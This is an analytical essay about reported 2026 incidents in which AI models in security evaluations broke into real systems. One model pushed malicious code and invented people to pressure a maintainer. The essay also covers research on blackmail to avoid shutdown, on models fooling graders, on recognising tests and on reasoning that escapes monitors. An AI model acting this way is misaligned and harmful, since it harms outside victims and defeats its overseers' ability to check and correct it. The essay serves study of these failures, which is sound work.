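To test whether a model could help criminals, developers ask it to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. They usually switch off some of the safeguards that protect ordinary users, to measure everything the model can do. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

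Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own tests two days later. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The company had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the two victims the company had reached had not noticed anything.

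In August, Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, when it came across test runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. Its testers had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they found that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and an OpenAI model took two.

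In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

Unauthorised actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, compared with one in 23,500 of the runs in Anthropic's first search. The two rates can't be compared directly, because AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Many of Anthropic's runs may also never have had a working connection.

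The incidents also had different immediate causes. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's models had found a way out, that Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and that AISI had done so deliberately. In all of these cases, he said, nobody was monitoring the tests.

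### An explanation that did not last

In its July report, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). It thought the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, arguably with good reason. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real.

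By 9 September, Anthropic had revised its explanation to blame biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as the open connection. Its researchers had restarted the models from different points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

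The July account resembles what Tinsley and colleagues call a resilient reading of a near miss, in which people credit their defences for an escape that owed a lot to chance. It was also the more comfortable explanation for Anthropic. But the company publicly corrected it within six weeks, after putting the model back in the same situation many times to see how often things went wrong. Air accident investigators can't do this with a flight crew.

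### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused its security tests and built software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to monitor the model throughout each test and to check beforehand that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, since models are more likely to look outside the environment when a task is impossible. Prompts should now tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these changes and acknowledges that an earlier security drive missed the tests, especially those run by outsiders. The company had begun that large drive in April and moved about 150 engineers onto security, reliability and privacy.

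AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its security tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It had accepted the risk of doing so with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI (2026) wrote in October that it had since done extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring.

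Correcting the models' behaviour is harder than correcting the test environment. When Anthropic recreated part of the problem in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. This improvement is uncertain, because in a closely related simulation the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have improved through better training or have become better at recognising tests.

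AISI's researchers also found that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what it will do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. Misleading reasoning can defeat safety checks as well as confuse investigators. A new Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch such behaviour.

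### Whether other developers learned

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start its search within two days, and Anthropic later designed new tests using details OpenAI had published. Anthropic also urged other developers to check their records. AISI set out lessons for other testers and warned the people the model had contacted on GitHub, a software site.

Anthropic stopped its own security tests on 23 July and knew by the next day that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, most of them by the same model, began on 25 July. Neither organisation's first report mentions a warning from one to the other. A warning about the model's behaviour might have helped, though one about faulty isolation might not have, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Similarly, in 1974 United Airlines had no accepted way to tell every other airline quickly about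 the approach to Dulles.

The behaviour appeared again in a later model from another company. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked software outside the limits of a simulated test, despite instructions not to (Markovic, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*). This time the testers had kept the attacks inside a simulation.

Outside testing is voluntary. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company for the first time released a model without sending it to the institute. This may be partly because Anthropic had paused outside security tests of unreleased models after the July incidents.

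### What the law required

The public disclosures about the security tests appear to have been voluntary. Neither Anthropic's July report nor AISI's August report mentions a legal duty to disclose. California's law probably did not cover the incidents, since nobody was hurt and the exception for deception applies only to models that deceive their own developer. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which may include some of the break-ins, but a confidential report to the AI Office would not necessarily become public. These duties apply to developers, so they did not bind AISI. The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

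Companies also choose what to reveal about criminals who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes selected operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves the decision largely to the company.

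### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI can also find weaknesses in ordinary software before attackers do, but someone has to fix them. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, and finding flaws faster does not give them more time. Suppose an AI reports 5,000 flaws and maintainers fix 200 of them, or 4%. Even if the 5,000 flaws accounted for 80% of the risk of a disaster, the fixes would reduce the total risk by only about 3% in the simple model of incidents and catastrophes.

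The true share fixed may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the list, and they had received some of the reports only recently. Some flaws could do more damage than others, and maintainers may be fixing the most dangerous first. Still, under the simple model of incidents and catastrophes, if the share fixed stayed at 4%, even a search that revealed the causes behind 80% of the risk would reduce the risk by only about 3%. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, and finding flaws faster does not give them more time to fix them.

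### How much of the record is missing

Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents it eventually found, although the company had full access to its own records. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Outsiders had little chance of finding these events on their own, since even the first victims Anthropic reached did not know anything had happened.

In its August report, AISI wrote that it was also auditing its older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. No law required other developers to do the same. A developer that never looked would have no incidents to disclose, so its public record would look better than Anthropic's even if its models were no safer.

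## Which of the patterns fit AI

After the incidents of 2026, AI developers searched their records, sealed their tests and published what they had learned, much as airlines do after a near miss. The five tests help judge whether these steps also prepare anyone for an AI catastrophe.

### Shared causes

People fear several different AI catastrophes. A capable model might escape human control, a terrorist might use one to make a biological weapon, or a fault in a popular model might disable many hospitals or power companies at once. An incident can share causes with one of these but not the others. For example, a criminal who persuades a chatbot to write scam messages may have found a weakness that a terrorist could use too, but the fraud is little evidence about whether models will resist control. A dispute over training on copyrighted books probably shares causes with none of these catastrophes.

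The most likely precursors of a loss of control are cases where a model pursues a score or a task in ways its developers did not want. Training often rewards a model when a grader judges that it has succeeded, so the model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that the models had achieved something they had not, occasionally even when the reviewers had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. A more capable model with the same habit could mislead the people overseeing it about something much more important.

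On the other hand, a model that cheats on a programming task may have no aim beyond the score, whereas taking control from people would require long-term plans. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If the danger comes mainly from abilities that models do not have yet, today's incidents will reveal only a small part of it.

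Researchers can test for shared causes more directly in AI than in most fields, because they can change a model's training and see which behaviours change together. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) does this with a failure Anthropic had reported the year before, in which models in fictional scenarios sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model could not use tools. When a scenario let Claude act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

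They then compared several remedies. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
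| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two remedies did equally well on the tests, but training on scenarios like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice did best in those audits, although its training data resembled the tests much less.

Training an AI on scenarios like those in the test therefore resembles the bad case in the simple model of incidents and catastrophes, where small incidents nearly disappear but most of the risk remains. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar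 situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

### Correction

Teaching a model broader principles sometimes works better than correcting it case by case. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, together with stories about AIs behaving well. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the models' rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training. But these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they may work less well on more capable models.

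Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same on realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. This suggests that the method is not reliable, though it does not refute Anthropic's result, because OpenAI used a different model and different documents. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says he thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

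Deleting bad examples from the training data is not reliable either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied how a version of Google's Gemini had acquired traits such as blackmail in fictional scenarios and confusion about the date. The traits came largely from an earlier "teacher" model that had written the answers Gemini learned from. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the questions did not.

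In the most encouraging study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. If AI can do this work, correction has a better chance of keeping pace with new models. But all ten failures already had public tests, and Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

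*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why results might vary. In its economic model, a trainer corrects an agent in some situations, and the agent adjusts its preferences and acts on them in all others. When the trainer knows what kinds of preferences the agent could have, correcting it more strongly than a situation requires can improve its behaviour in other situations. When the preferences could take any form, the trainer cannot count on this benefit. Developers know a lot about how current models behave but much less about what their preferences could be.

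Someone also has to insist on a remedy. American reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents, but AI developers have no such arrangement, and a rival's accident may even bring them customers. They do all want to avoid a disaster that leads governments to restrict all of them. A similar fear moved the nuclear industry to act in 1979, when strong inspectors reinforced it.

The European Commission comes closest to being an independent body that can compel fixes. Under the EU's AI Act, it can tell the provider of a powerful general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The new California and New York laws deal mainly with safety plans and incident reports, and neither gives an agency a power comparable to the NRC's power to close a plant.

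AI developers can at least apply a fix quickly once they have one. A company that runs its model on its own computers can replace it for every customer within hours, whereas American airlines could not fly the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. A company loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with a copy can keep running the old version.

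### Exposure

When a release goes smoothly, people have a reason to give the next model more freedom. AISI's tests with open internet access were a small example. On a much larger scale, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Good safety records are unlikely to be the only reason for this adoption, since companies also adopt AI because it is useful. Some companies may take extra risks because they assume, as some investors did before 2008, that someone will step in if things go wrong.

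In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to change society more slowly than it improves, because people and organisations take time to adapt. If they are right, institutions may have time to learn before they depend on AI for everything. But even slow adoption can outpace learning. For example, a power company might take five years to bring AI into its control rooms but need eight to work out how to do so safely.

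In the simple model, the benefit of fixing problems depends heavily on the share of the risk that incidents reveal. Suppose exposure doubles every year, and developers fix 90% of the causes that incidents reveal. If those causes account for 80% of the risk, one round of fixes cuts the risk by 72%, and growth in exposure returns it to its original level after about 22 months. If they account for only 10%, that takes about seven weeks. If developers did equally well every year on the risk that remained, the risk, including the growth in exposure, would fall by 44% a year in the first case and rise by 82% a year in the second.

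### Upkeep

Seventeen years passed between SARS and COVID-19. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems in July 2026, and by early December Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.2. An institution that loses a tenth of its experienced staff each year would have 17% of them left after 17 years, but 96% after five months. Most people who dealt with one model's failures will therefore still be there for the next model.

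Such short gaps also mean that lessons go out of date quickly. Kutasov and colleagues report that safety training based on conversations was good enough when people mostly used Claude as a chatbot, but not once models began to use tools and act on their own. Developers also learned to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. By comparison, masks and quarantine worked against both SARS and COVID-19.

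Governments struggle with this pace more than developers do. South Korea had more than four years between MERS and COVID-19 to change its laws and rehearse. New York's reporting law will take effect in January 2027, when developers will have replaced many of the models that existed when legislators wrote it. Laws that refer to particular abilities or methods will probably become outdated sooner than laws that establish who is in charge.

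Some safety practices can carry over from one AI model to the next. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) explains that the company tests its monitoring on both recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Old incidents therefore remain useful, as old accidents do in flight simulator training, but a monitor that catches last year's attacks may still miss a new kind.

### Scale

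In a large AI crisis, many copies of a model might fail or misbehave within hours, in several countries and at companies that have never worked together. Institutions would need to be able to respond even if they had not anticipated the cause.

Reporting channels would be useful in almost any crisis, as long as the people who use them have no strong reason to hide bad news. China's online system for reporting diseases failed in Wuhan because local officials had such a reason. Emergency powers have to exist beforehand, because legislators cannot write a good law in a few hours. Taiwan could open its command centre before its first confirmed case of COVID-19 because the law already allowed it. For AI, someone would need clear authority to order a shutdown, and developers would need to know whose order to follow.

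Expert staff can adapt to a problem nobody planned for, but there may not be enough of them. A government could borrow engineers from one developer to investigate a failure at another, but if the same weakness affected all developers at once, each would need its own engineers.

Switching off an AI model that helps to run hospitals or power grids could itself cause serious harm. AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of the alert in July, but it controlled the computers, and no hospital depended on those runs. The order to land every aircraft on 11 September 2001 worked because pilots and controllers already knew how to land at unplanned airports. Companies that rely on AI would similarly need to practise working without it, which they have little reason to do while it works well.

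Speed is also a problem for any response that relies on people to investigate each case. Hong Kong's contact tracers could handle dozens of cases a day but not thousands. OpenAI's system sends suspicious activity through several automated checks and investigations before a human responds. It should therefore handle more cases than a purely human team, but it covers only activity on OpenAI's own systems.

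### Will warnings help?

The histories of electrical safety, which Zaremba cites, and aviation support OpenAI's case for learning from each release while the stakes are low. In both fields, people could study each accident and apply the lesson to equipment that had not changed much. Finance is a worse precedent for OpenAI, because the American authorities handled a crisis every few years and were still ill prepared in 2008. Unlike studying incident reports, learning from releases also exposes people to each new system before anyone has learned from it.

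Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect very capable models to be widely available, so they do not want safety to depend only on aligning models or keeping them away from dangerous people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it like a separate species. Taiwan and Singapore are good precedents for resilience, since their preparations for another SARS helped against a virus that spread differently. But experts rated the United States and Britain the best-prepared countries just before COVID-19, so a society's resilience is easy to overestimate.

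The comparison with electricity also depends on institutions having enough time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure progress towards it as an early warning. They still expect institutions to determine how quickly AI is adopted, because faster research would not automatically make hospitals or governments adapt faster. But faster research would give those institutions more new dangers to adapt to each year.

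Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect much less from warnings. *Will there be warning shots?* compares AI developers unfavourably with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. NASA then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares think NASA learned so much from the fire because it understood the spacecraft and already had a nearly working design. They argue that AI developers cannot explain their models' failures in that way, so they retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

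However, understanding a machine does not guarantee a good response. In the later shuttle program, NASA's engineers also understood their spacecraft well, but managers came to accept damage to its seals and heat shield, and two crews died. Institutions can also sometimes respond well without such understanding, as governments did when they contained SARS in 2003 while scientists were still learning about the virus.

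The August 2025 claim about developers is also less true than it was. Kutasov and colleagues traced blackmail to a gap in training, and Anthropic reran its 2026 incidents with different evidence to see what made the model attack. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a bad trait more common. None of this work is yet as precise as finding the damaged wire. It mostly identifies the conditions that produce a behaviour and doesn't fully explain what happens inside the model.

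Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would draw the right lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for example, developers might argue that they had to build more capable AI to defend against the next one. They point out that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. The mild influenza pandemic of 2009 is better evidence for this worry than COVID-19, because Britain and France misread an event whose cause nobody disputed. South Korea's reforms after MERS show that a government can also draw a useful lesson quickly.

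The writer Gwern goes further in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* and argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some users. Some people saw the threats as a sign of danger, and others as a funny bug that Microsoft could easily patch. Gwern expects early attempts at deception by AI systems to look just as clumsy and harmless. The experiments on near misses support him, but airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was plain.

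Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people can learn to recognise AI dangers in advance. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she imagines an AI that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and most of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and know what to do next.

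Elmore's conditions explain some of the history well. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments agreed on two conventions about nuclear accidents within five months, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and its members' trust. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty two years later, with negotiations already under way and industry developing substitutes for the harmful chemicals. However, understanding a warning is not enough. The engineers who studied the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 understood the problem, but nobody with authority acted on their advice.

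The rule that institutions must prepare first has an exception. American power companies founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, with no similar body to build on. They were a fairly small group, ran similar reactors and feared that one more accident could close every plant. The leading AI developers are also a small group, but they compete much harder, and each may hope that the public will blame only the company that had the accident.

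### A system that behaves well until it is too late

The most important difference between AI and the earlier cases is that a capable AI system might behave well because it knows people are watching, and misbehave only once they can no longer correct it. Neither a faulty valve nor a virus behaves differently because it is being watched. The closest precedent is the hijackers of 2001, who exploited what airlines had learned from earlier hijackings.

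Models can already recognise some tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score of 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but had realised that it was being tested. Its training on similar scenarios probably also helped it pass.

A model's good test record can therefore be weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model never misbehaves, while a dangerous one misbehaves in a fifth of the tests it believes are real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If the model cannot recognise tests, passing 20 of them lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to about 1%. If a dangerous model would recognise 95% of the tests, the same record lowers the chance only to about 45%, because about 19 of the 20 tests could not have revealed the danger.

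The usual reply is that weaker systems will fail visibly first. If models get better at deception gradually, some should try to deceive people before they are good enough to succeed, and people will catch them. The record so far supports this. Developers and testers have caught models cheating, attacking real systems and recognising tests, all without a catastrophe. Developers can also copy a model, put it in thousands of different situations and examine its internal activity, whereas hijackers could plan in private for years.

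Yudkowsky and Soares answer that danger need not grow in proportion to visible harm, since a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. There may be no stage at which a model can do something unmistakably alarming but is still too weak to be dangerous. As models get better at reasoning without writing anything down, people also have less chance to notice a failed attempt.

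Correcting visible failures could remove the warning they provide. If developers keep training models against every kind of misbehaviour they detect, the remaining misbehaviour will increasingly be the kind they cannot detect. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this problem by judging their remedies on tests they had kept out of the training data. A developer that trains on all its tests may get perfect scores but be unable to tell whether it has corrected the model or only taught it to pass the tests.
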